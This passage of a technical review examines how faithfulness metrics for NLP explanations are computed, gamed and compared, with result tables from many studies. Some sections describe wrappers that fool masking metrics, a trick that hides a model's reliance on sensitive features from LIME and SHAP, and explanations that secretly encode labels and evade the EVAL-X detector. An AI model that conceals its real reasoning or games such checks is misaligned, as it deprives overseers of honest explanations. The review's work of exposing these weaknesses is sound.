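This experiment proves that a high score alone can't establish that an explanation is good. It isn't evidence that published scores are inflated, because researchers don't normally build such wrappers. But ordinary training may also unintentionally change how a model responds to masked text, as probably happened with the adversarially trained comment classifiers. Such changes are a bigger problem for comparisons between models than for comparisons between explanation methods on one ordinary model.

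Hsia and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks. People compete for the highest score on a benchmark, so that competition should lead to real improvements, as it did in image recognition. Their conclusion is a good reason not to rank explanation methods on a public leaderboard, but a weaker reason to distrust a score that nobody has tried to raise.

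A wrapper would also be easy to find. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used a similar trick to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reply that such attacks work only on people who can't, or don't, look inside the model. A tester who couldn't look inside could still measure accuracy on masked text. With a tenth of the words missing from each review, the wrapped model would be wrong about as often as the original was right.

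### Explanations that encode the answer

Some classifiers are designed to produce an explanation with each prediction. A selector picks a few words or punctuation marks as the explanation, and a predictor classifies the text from those alone. If developers train the two together, the selector can learn to signal the class through its choices. For example, it could select a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The predictor would then be highly accurate, but the explanation would not show readers any evidence for the classification.

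In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a system called L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel. It was right 96.0% of the time because its selector recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the chosen pixel, from which its predictor read the digit.

EVAL-X detects explanations that encode the label in their choice of features by replacing the predictor with an independent evaluator. The evaluator learns to predict the correct label from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. These random masks carry no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn a code from them. On the pixels L2X selected, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. ROAR lacks this protection because its new models train on inputs masked according to the explanations.

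Hsia and colleagues found two ways to encode a label and still pass EVAL-X. Both start from the class that a film-review classifier has predicted:

- *Word frequencies*: select the words in the review that are most typical of that class in the training data.
- *Queries*: try words on the evaluator and select one that makes it choose that class.

The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%, and Hsia and colleagues counted an explanation as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10 points lower. When they chose words by frequency, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one word, which counts as detected. It was 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with a hundred, and both pass. With direct access to the evaluator, one word was enough to match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and let them vote, and this method passed with 50 words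 or more.

EVAL-X fails only partly on the word-frequency method. It measures how well the selected words predict the label, and "terrible" in a negative review is evidence for that label. But selecting the word doesn't show whether or how the classifier used it, so a high EVAL-X score is not evidence of faithfulness to the classifier.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows the values of those features. One of their examples amounts to three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a 90% of the time, and otherwise it matches b 90% of the time. An explanation may show only one coin:

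| Coin shown | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| a if c is heads, otherwise b | 90% |
| always a | 70% |
| always c | 50% |

The first explanation encodes, because c determines which coin it shows but stays hidden. It still scores higher than the two that don't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes if the score uses the logarithm of the evaluator's probabilities. The guarantee doesn't help when explanations have to be short, as in this example, and it doesn't hold for accuracy, since showing all three coins would also give 90%.

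The proposed metric STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice of features adds. It was used to test Llama 3, a large language model, on invented reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 was instructed to list every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective that was. Encoding can therefore occur even when the instructions discourage it.

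ROAR does worse than EVAL-X here. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give an encoding explanation the best possible score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that an attribution with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score. It also finds that simple processing steps that don't use the model often raise scores, because ROAR is biased towards blurry attributions.

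### When the metric resembles the method

Even without any encoding or deception, a metric can favour one method because both remove words in the same way. Ju and colleagues point out that AOPC with a single deleted token is the same calculation as leave-one-out. They conclude that masking metrics are themselves attribution methods, and that using one to score another method measures how similar the two are, not faithfulness.

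To demonstrate this, they compared three methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2:

- Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn.
- Marg replaces each word with alternatives that BERT considers likely and averages the results.
- HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with padding tokens.

They then scored each method in three ways, with higher scores better in each column:

| Method | Important words deleted | Important words replaced by BERT's suggestions | Unimportant words padded |
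|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it, so a researcher could make any of the three look best. The strength of this effect varies. Marg's lead in the second column is only 0.013, and HEDGE comes last in both tests that remove important words. HEDGE scores best only when the test keeps those words and pads the rest, which measures something closer to sufficiency. The choice of replacement function can therefore change which method ranks first when scores are close, but it doesn't make every ranking arbitrary.

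Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that leave-one-out gets the best possible score on the most-informative-token metric, at least with two classes, and on a rank version of the correlation metric. On the rank version, leave-one-out scored exactly 1 in their experiment and LIME scored 0.527.

An explanation method's resemblance to the metric doesn't guarantee a high score when the metric removes several words together. Zhou and Shah measured comprehensiveness by deleting words one after another, and leave-one-out scored only 0.509, while integrated gradients, which deletes nothing, scored 0.525. Leave-one-out probably scored lower because it handles redundancy between words poorly.

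LIME raises the same concern because it also learns from texts with missing words. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that the M⁴ benchmark paper acknowledged that its metric's resemblance to LIME may skew the results.

### Searching for the highest score

If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, the obvious way to explain a prediction is to search for the words that score best on it. Hase and colleagues compared such searches with standard methods, allowing each about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation.

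The simplest search method, random search, draws random sets of words, scores each with the metric and keeps the best. It is much stronger than a random baseline, which draws a single ranking without using the model. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries small changes, keeping those that improve the score.

The main results cover five of the six datasets tested, each with standard models and with counterfactually trained ones, which had seen masked texts in training. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of these ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points on a 100-point scale, but LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in seven. Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all ten and the best comprehensiveness in nine.

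LIME's worse scores are not strong evidence that it is unfaithful. The searches directly optimised the score used for the comparison, while LIME fitted a linear model. The searches could also choose a separate set of words for each masking level, so the best 5% of words didn't have to be among the best 10%, whereas LIME had to use one ranking throughout.

Zhou and Shah instead searched for a single ranking, using beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Edin and colleagues later used nearly the same procedure to find score limits. A search for comprehensiveness alone would get a normalised score of 1 whenever it found the upper limit, so the normalised score couldn't measure the search's quality.

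Zhou and Shah therefore used other tests as well. They randomised the labels of film reviews and planted words that gave away the new label, in six versions. Some versions added a word or a sentence, and others replaced common words such as "a" with "the". The last column gives precision, the share of planted words ranked at the top, averaged over the six versions from their published results:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Fraction of tokens (lower is better) | Precision on planted words |
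|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% | 0.62 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 0.72 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% | 0.65 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 0.20 |

Beam search was also slightly faster than LIME. With the smallest beam, it still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 in less than a tenth of LIME's time.

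Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search had only found words that happen to confuse the model in one particular combination. They shuffled the rankings slightly, which should break up such combinations. Beam search's scores fell a little faster than the others but generally remained competitive, so any overfitting of this kind was mild.

Beam search has higher comprehensiveness than LIME, but the two have the same average precision in finding the planted words. The plain gradient has much lower comprehensiveness than integrated gradients but slightly higher precision. Comprehensiveness and precision were measured on different models, because planting words requires retraining, but the results suggest that a gain in comprehensiveness need not make an explanation more accurate.

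### The dispute over optimising the metric

Zhou and Shah recommend using the search directly. In their view, anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has no reason to prefer LIME. Hase and colleagues agree only for counterfactually trained models. They argue that a search on a standard model can exploit the model's erratic responses to unfamiliar text.

Ju and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and advise against using masking metrics to compare attribution methods. No replacement function is known to be the faithful one, so they see no basis for treating any one function's results as the truth. They would rather researchers work on the flaws in evaluation than compete for better scores.

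Both sides start from much the same observation, which Zhou and Shah call the duality of definition and evaluation. Every metric defines an explanation, the one that scores best on it, and every explanation method can become a metric that rewards similarity to its output. They accept that a score therefore cannot show which definition is best. Their answer is to test whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation.

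The choice depends on what the explanation is for. If a developer wants the few words whose deletion most reduces the model's confidence, a search looks for them directly, while LIME only approximates the answer. If the developer wants to know how much each word contributed, the highest-scoring ranking can be wrong, as it was for the toy model f₄. Ju and colleagues are right that a masking score can't determine which of these goals matters, but their advice is too strong for a developer who has already chosen one.

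### Scores on a metric used in training

The risk is greatest when a developer trains the model itself to do well on the metric. If comprehensiveness is part of the training objective, training rewards the model for losing confidence whenever the highlighted words are missing, even if the remaining words still support its answer. The model could learn to behave like Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. Counterfactual training doesn't create this incentive, because it hides random words and keeps the correct label.

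Tuning only the explanation method doesn't change how the model responds to masking, so a high score still reflects real effects of masking. But if the tuned method outscores untuned ones, that mainly shows that the tuning worked. The same applies, on a smaller scale, when a researcher tries several settings for LIME and reports the one with the highest comprehensiveness.

Recent papers try to address this by varying the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the curves produced by adding and removing features. It evaluates the method with two kinds of replacement and with a separate metric, the smallest change that alters the predicted class. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains models to give short explanations sufficient for their predictions. It trains and tests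 them under several definitions of a missing feature, and acknowledges that no single definition fully captures a model's behaviour.

Zhou and Shah's results illustrate that a second masking metric is only a partly independent check. The search kept its lead over LIME on the fraction-of-tokens metric, which also deletes words in ranked order, but lost it on the planted words. Planted words are harder to optimise for because the explanation method has no access to their positions.

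## Large generative models and written explanations

A classifier returns a probability for each class, so it is clear which number a masking test should track. A generative language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the answer may be several paragraphs long. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) lists four things that can vary independently: the output to explain, the parts of the input that may receive credit, what the researcher holds fixed, and how the model generates its text. A faithfulness test has to alter the parts that may receive credit and re-score the output being explained. If an explanation concerns one sentence of an answer, the test should measure the drop in that sentence's probability rather than in the probability of the whole answer.

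### Scoring a generated answer

When the answer is a single label, such as "positive", the metrics for classifiers need little change. For a longer answer, a researcher can keep the model's original text and measure how probable it remains after masking. The log-probability of an answer r with m tokens, given a prompt x, is

log P(r | x) = Σ log P(rⱼ | x, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 1, …, m

The total drop in an answer's log-probability doesn't show whether masking slightly weakened the whole answer or removed one fact. Suppose masking lowers the probability of each token in a 50-token answer from 0.9 to 0.8. The answer's log-probability falls by 5.9. It falls by the same amount if one token drops from 0.9 to 0.0025 and the other 49 don't change.

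The researcher can also let the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one. This is the only option when a commercial provider returns text without probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* shows how much the choice of score matters. The study prompted models to write short biographies from lists of facts, and had several methods select the facts behind one sentence of each biography. It then reran the models with only the selected facts, for sufficiency, and without them, for comprehensiveness. It measured how much of the original sentence survived in three ways:

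- *Entailment*: a second model judges whether the new text supports or contradicts the sentence.
- *Cosine similarity*: the sentence is compared with the closest sentence in the new text.
- *Normalised log-likelihood*: (L(x′) − L(∅)) / (L(x) − L(∅)), where L is the log-probability of the original sentence, x′ the altered prompt and ∅ an empty one. The study limits the result to between 0 and 1.

The table gives sufficiency minus comprehensiveness for Llama 3.1 8B. Higher is better, because all three scores measure what survives:

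| How the facts were selected | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to text-only access | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| The study's own method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's ratings of its own prompt | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching picks the facts whose wording resembles the sentence, without using the model. Among the eight methods tested, it ranked sixth by entailment and first by log-likelihood. Its success is plausible because the models were told to use only the listed facts, so a fact that shares a sentence's wording is probably its source. But log-likelihood favors exact wording, while a paraphrase can also score well on entailment.

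Methods can also select different numbers of facts, and selecting more facts tends to widen the gap regardless of how good the selection is. The random baseline selects few facts, which may be why its gaps are negative rather than near zero.

### Reasoning between the prompt and the answer

Suppose a prompt reads "Tom has three boxes. Each box holds four pens", and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, so Tom has 12 pens." If a researcher masks the second sentence of the prompt but keeps "3 × 4 =", the model will still give "12" a probability close to 1. If the model has to write a new answer from the masked prompt, it lacks the information to work out the total. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* notes that a model's own output can be among the things held fixed. In this example, whether the output is held fixed determines whether the masked sentence appears to matter.

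Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that attributions need to follow influence through the generated text. Most methods add up only each prompt sentence's direct influence on the output. Suppose the final sentence of an output takes 70% of its influence from an earlier generated sentence and 30% from the second sentence of the prompt, and the earlier generated sentence depends entirely on the first sentence of the prompt. Counting only direct influence gives the second prompt sentence all the credit, while following the path gives 70% to the first and 30% to the second.

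To test this, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the most important, and tracked the probability of the original output. They used five attribution methods, four models with three to eight billion parameters, and multi-step tasks. Following the paths gave better scores in all 80 comparisons in the main results, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. Scores improved by an average of 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other tasks.

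The researchers had inserted irrelevant sentences into the maths problems, so they could also partly check the attributions against the sentences known to be relevant. They measured coverage, the share of the relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. Following the paths improved coverage in 17 of 20 cases, but the best attribution method by coverage was not always the best by masking score. For Llama 3 3B, integrated gradients had a coverage of 0.635, against 0.437 for ReAGent, a method that replaces parts of the input with another model's suggestions. But ReAGent had the better masking score (0.204 against 0.229, lower being better). The same reversal occurred for Qwen 3 8B. ReAGent may have scored better on masking because it resembles the masking test more closely. Coverage is also an imperfect measure, since a faithful attribution need not divide credit evenly.

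### What may be masked, and what replaces it

A prompt usually contains instructions as well as evidence. If masking removes "Answer yes or no", the model may stop giving either answer, and the label's probability will fall because the prompt no longer states the task. Masking only the evidence avoids this, but it leaves the instructions untested, and they can be among the most influential words. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) found high scores for the words "Sentence" and "Question", which marked the parts of a prompt.

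In an example from the sentence-level study, a model explains why people say "half a dozen". For one sentence of the answer, the study's method gives 82% of the credit to the instruction "Explain like I'm five" and 18% to the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to judge the same case, gives 20% to the instruction and 80% to the question. One could defend either split, because the question set the topic and the instruction set the style.

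Where a model has no mask token, researchers have chosen different substitutes:

| Study | Output scored | Unit | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DMDIntel* | Accuracy and confidence | Token | Whitespace |
| Walker and Ewetz | Probability of the original output | Sentence | End-of-sequence tokens |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Log-probability of the whole response | Token | An average over possible tokens |
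| *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* | Survival of one sentence | Sentence | Nothing |

None of these replacement tokens is neutral. For example, an end-of-sequence token normally marks where a text stops, so a model may treat whatever came before it as a separate document. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* blocks attention to the chosen tokens instead of inserting anything.

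Shilpika and colleagues define a token's importance as

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. This needs no special token, and the model's input is mostly plausible text. However, computing the average exactly requires running the model once for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position. The study covered seven prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion parameters.

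*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts the soft-masking metrics, soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, to models such as Llama, and controls how much information remains in the input. The paper reports that its versions can expose dense but unselective attributions, which the original metrics could score highly.

Masking sentences instead of tokens saves computing time. A 300-token prompt with 15 sentences takes about 300 runs to mask token by token, but 15 to mask sentence by sentence. Removing a whole sentence also tends to leave more natural text than removing scattered words. But the result can't show whether the model relied on a single word, such as "not", or on the rest of the sentence. Methods that score tokens also need their scores converted to sentence scores. The sentence-level study does this by adding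 up the token scores in each sentence, which can favour long sentences.

### Memory, refusals and unstable answers

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that masking tests are unreliable for large language models. Their paper is about explanations that models write for their own answers, but their objections also apply to attributions. Their main objection is that a model may disregard the input and answer from what it learned in training. They cite studies in which models still predicted a sentiment after all the words expressing one were removed, and answered questions without the necessary information.

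The sentence-level study also attributes its comprehensiveness scores to memory. When the selected facts were removed from Llama's input, the entailment score for the original sentence stayed above 0.4 for every text-only method. But the scoring rule may be partly responsible. It discards the "neutral" verdict, so a new biography that omits the original sentence's claim is still scored as supporting or contradicting it, and could easily score near 0.5.

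Another objection is that a prompt full of gaps can trigger unusual behaviour, such as a refusal. If the model refuses, the probability of its original answer falls sharply, and the explanation gets a better faithfulness score. Masking the same number of random words shows how often gaps alone have this effect. A refusal can also be the right response, because a model should say it can't check a claim when the evidence has been masked.

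Small changes to a prompt can also matter. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer. Shilpika and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B gave a muddled answer to a prompt that began with the word "Passage", but a coherent one when they changed it to the made-up word "Passentence". Even identical prompts can produce different answers from one run to the next. Reading probabilities directly removes the randomness of sampling, and averaging over several runs reduces it.

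Sensitivity and randomness are noise, which a researcher can estimate with repeated runs and random baselines. Memory is a different problem, because a faithful explanation should reveal that a model is ignoring its input. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model makes the same prediction without the words an explanation marks as important, that can be evidence against the explanation.

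### When an unchanged answer counts against an explanation

A researcher asks the question about the headquarters of Newport County again, this time with a passage that gives the correct answer. The model answers "Newport", and an attribution ranks "Newport" in the passage highest. When the researcher masks that word, the answer stays the same, so the attribution scores low. The model may never have used the passage, in which case the attribution is wrong and the low score is correct. Or the model may have taken the answer from the passage and relied on memory only after the word was masked. In that case, the attribution was right about the original prediction and the low score is misleading. Memory then acts like the second input of a pair in the toy model f₃, where either input is enough.

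A passage that contradicts the model's memory, such as the one that names Ankara, helps to separate these cases because the model is unlikely to produce the passage's answer from memory. If removing the words that an attribution ranks highest doesn't change the answer, that is good evidence against the attribution, provided the remaining text doesn't reveal the city.

If masking doesn't change the answer, that isn't evidence against an explanation that attributes the answer to words still in the prompt. The question itself contains "Newport County", which may be enough for the model to produce the answer, and a test that masks only the passage can't detect this. A label's probability can also drop a lot without the label changing.

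Comparing methods also requires checking how much masking the entire passage changes the probability. If it hardly changes, as with the pruned Mistral model, no ranking of the passage's words can score well. Low scores are then evidence against any claim that those words were necessary, but they don't show which method is better. A method that must divide a fixed amount of credit among the words cannot indicate that none of them mattered.

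### Explanations written by the model

Asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, a model might answer "No, because she is a singer." Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't apply directly to this explanation, because it doesn't rank the words of the input. The word "singer" isn't in the question, so there is nothing to mask. Masking "Rihanna" would make the question unanswerable without testing the stated reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, compare seven metrics that researchers use instead:

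- *Counterfactual edits* add a random adjective or adverb to the input. An explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the added word.
- *Corrupted reasoning* covers four tests of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Three of them cut it short, add mistakes or replace it with dots, and the answer should change. The fourth paraphrases it, and the answer should stay the same.
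- *CC-SHAP* calculates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns.
- *Simulatability* measures how much better another model predicts the answer after reading the explanation.

### Causal diagnosticity

The original diagnosticity measure needs explanations that are known to be worse. Random token scores work for attributions, but random text would be too obviously wrong as a written explanation. Zaman and Srivastava instead make two versions of a model, one edited to give Berlin as the capital of France and the other to give London. Both should answer "No" to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations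 in which a metric scores the faithful one higher.

The main experiments made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and used explanations composed to match the edits. There were four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting the objects that belong to a category, and answering questions that take several steps. With two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, that makes eight results per metric. CC-SHAP has two rows because it works for explanations written before or after the answer:

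| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Results above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 | 8 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 | 6 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 | 5 of 8 |
| Mistakes added to reasoning | 0.405 | 0.599 | 4 of 8 |
| Reasoning replaced by dots | 0.266 | 0.824 | 4 of 8 |
| Reasoning cut short | 0.286 | 0.752 | 2 of 8 |
| Simulatability | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0 of 8 |
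| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 of 8 |

Paraphrasing did best, but it beat chance by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight cases. No metric significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions. In a separate test of four metrics on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, results did not consistently improve with model size.

The highest scores in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.939 and 0.898, are also the least trustworthy. Both come from Gemma on the analogy task, where the edits often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It did so less than half the time on analogies, so the labels for this task may be wrong.

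The score of 0.824 for replacing the reasoning with dots comes from Qwen on fact-checking, where the edits worked well. When the researchers edited the model's weights instead of its prompt, the score fell to 0.459. They report that the fact-checking results of the two editing methods have a correlation of 0.91, but this depends on simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score near zero under both methods. Among the other six results, the correlation is slightly negative.

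The near-zero scores understate how good these metrics are, because the metrics return only yes or no and ties pull their scores down, as they did for the most-informative-token metric. Zaman and Srivastava compared yes-or-no versions of the four corrupted-reasoning tests with continuous versions that measure the change in the answer's score. The continuous versions did better in all 16 comparisons on Qwen. On fact-checking, for example, the score for the test with dots rose from 0.008 to 0.824. But much of the gain comes from breaking ties, and five of the 16 continuous scores were still below 0.5. Continuous versions are more useful because they can rank explanations that would otherwise tie, though they may still rank the wrong one higher.

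Like masking, some of these metrics can give the model unfamiliar input. Cutting a chain of thought short can leave half a sentence, and Zaman and Srivastava suggest that Qwen and Gemma may react differently to such fragments. On fact-checking, this truncation test scored 0.752 for Qwen and 0.416 for Gemma.

### Disagreement between metrics for written explanations

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two other metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for their own answers. One asks the model to rewrite its explanation in support of a different answer, then asks the original question again with the new explanation as context. The original explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes accordingly. The other metric, from a framework called LExT, averages three scores:

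- whether the explanation can answer questions generated from it;
- whether the model's answer changes when the explanation is rewritten to support another one;
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information once key words are missing.

On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, the two metrics disagreed on 48.3% of the explanations. Across all six datasets, the average was 50.4%, and individual model-dataset pairs ranged from 36% to 67%. The metrics disagreed this often even though one of LExT's three parts is almost the same test as the other metric.

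Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off. LExT produces a score between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues label an explanation faithful if it reaches the 75th percentile for its model and dataset. If the other metric accepted 90% of explanations and LExT accepted exactly 25%, they would disagree on at least 65%, even if they ranked every explanation in the same order. When scores are tied, more than a quarter of explanations can pass. For Mistral-7B on a set of school maths problems, at least 158 of 250 explanations passed a threshold meant to select the top quarter.

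The disagreement rate therefore shows that the label "faithful" depends heavily on which metric a researcher uses, but not how differently the metrics rank explanations. Even if the metrics agreed, that wouldn't establish that an explanation is faithful. Both test whether a model follows an explanation placed in front of it, so a model that follows any explanation it is given could pass even if its original answer had nothing to do with the reasons it gave.

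## How to choose a metric and what to report

Researchers have no standard protocol for testing explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for this purpose, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and reported no consensus on which ones to use. Researchers therefore have to choose a metric and defend the choice, which is easier if they first write down the claim that the scores should support.

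### From the claim to the test

Three papers could print similar tables of comprehensiveness scores and still make different kinds of claim:

- "LIME explains this complaints classifier better than integrated gradients does" compares two explanation methods on one model.
- "LIME explains BERT better than RoBERTa" compares two architectures, so it needs several trained models of each.
- "Pruning makes explanations less faithful" compares a model with an altered version of itself.

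Most of the other choices follow from the comparison:

1. Write the claim in one sentence and name the comparison it makes.
2. Check whether raw scores can support that comparison.
3. Choose a replacement function, and a second one to check the result.
4. Choose metrics that match the claim.
5. Add a random baseline, and score limits if the comparison needs them.
6. Decide how many inputs and how many trained models the claim requires.

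A researcher should settle all six before seeing the main results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the combination that favours a preferred method.

The claim also has to be about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's first guideline is that researchers should state whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility. Agreement with human annotators can't replace a masking score. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty compared the two on e-SNLI for three language models, using about 400 inputs per model, and found correlations below 0.04. With a sample of that size, they could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1, but not a strong one.

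### Which comparisons the scores support

| Comparison | Do raw scores support it? | Conditions | Wording the result can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation methods on one model | Yes | Same inputs, replacement function and number of masked tokens; a random baseline | "On this classifier, masking LIME's top-ranked words lowers confidence more than masking those of integrated gradients" |
| One architecture, different seeds | No | Scores normalised for each model and input | "Normalised scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.74 over ten seeds" |
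| Different architectures | No | Normalised scores; models that can handle masked text; several seeds of each | "LIME came closer to the best reachable score on these BERT models than on these RoBERTa models" |
| One model before and after training or pruning | No | As for architectures, plus accuracy and the effect of an empty input | "After pruning, masking LIME's top-ranked words lowered confidence less" |
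| Datasets | No | Same share of tokens masked; results by class; a judgement on whether removing words should change the answer | "LIME beat a random ranking on both datasets" |
| Single inputs | Only against other rankings of the same input | Many random rankings of that input | "This ranking scored better than 49 of 50 random ones" |

In the before-and-after row, the justified wording describes only how the scores changed. That description requires no normalising, but it isn't a claim that the explanations became less faithful.

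The advice on comparing models conflicts. Crothers and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Avoid comparing models with methods that assume every model responds consistently to partly masked text.
- Take the dataset into account, because on some tasks a good model should keep its answer when words disappear.
- Consider the trade-offs of a model that relies on very few words. Robustness to attack or fairness may matter more.

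Edin and colleagues allow comparisons between models if researchers normalise the scores. They recommend normalising unless the only goal is to rank explanation methods on a single model. This means normalising even when two models differ only in their random seed, and whenever readers should be able to judge a score as high or low by itself. They add that they tested too few models and tasks to be sure that comparisons of methods on one model never need normalising.

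Both groups have a point. Normalising doesn't correct a model's erratic response to unfamiliar text, so a sound comparison of architectures needs both normalised scores and models that can handle masked text. A researcher who can't provide both should leave the comparison out, following Crothers and colleagues.

A careful paper can still state the wrong conclusion. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* follows good practice for comparing methods by zeroing the same number of features for each and including a random baseline. But its data on the two model designs show only that one design loses more performance than the other when its highest-scored features are zeroed.

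### Choosing the replacement function

For classifiers trained in the ordinary way, Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token or the attention mask. If the researcher can still train the model, they recommend counterfactual training, combined with either of these or with deletion. They warn against preferring a standard model just because its higher scores make it seem "more easily explained".

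Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two replacement functions and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Their test keeps the top 20% of tokens, removes the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

score retained = (p(kept tokens) − p(empty input)) / (p(full input) − p(empty input))

It then does the same for 50 random token sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of these random sets that it beats.

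They illustrate this with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. If every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" is deleted, the probability is 0.72, so the two words retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the increase over the empty input. If the other words are instead replaced with words from other texts, the probability is 0.61 and the share is 39%. The win rates are 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement.

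The test covered seven language models and four English datasets. For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion, which suggests a good explanation, but 42.6% with infill, which suggests one worse than chance. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Gaps as large as Llama's were unusual. In 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the attention win rate stayed on the same side of 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence, when the replacement function changed.

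The two recommendations are compatible if the researcher names one main replacement function in advance and uses a second as a check. For a BERT classifier, the main function should be the mask token or the attention mask. Checking against zero vectors would add little, because Hase and colleagues have shown that zero vectors damage predictions more. For a generative model without a mask token, deletion and infill have different weaknesses, and neither is clearly better, so disagreement between them deserves more weight.

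Basu and Chakraborty's suggestion to treat two conflicting results as "informative bounds" goes too far, because a third replacement function might give a result outside that range.

If a model has no mask token, substituting another token for the removed words can make the test useless. On SST-2, attention scores for GPT-2 had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted but only 12.9% when they were replaced with an unknown-word token. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to degenerate outputs. Their formula also counts ties as losses, so the win rate would be low if GPT-2 gave the same answer whichever words remained.

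Researchers also disagree about whether to retrain the model. Basu and Chakraborty leave it as it is, because an audit should test the model that people use. Hase and colleagues prefer to retrain it, because the scores then depend more on what the model learned from its data. An auditor of a deployed system has to leave the model unchanged. A team that hasn't yet fine-tuned its classifier can follow Hase and colleagues and deploy the model it tested.

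### Choosing the metrics

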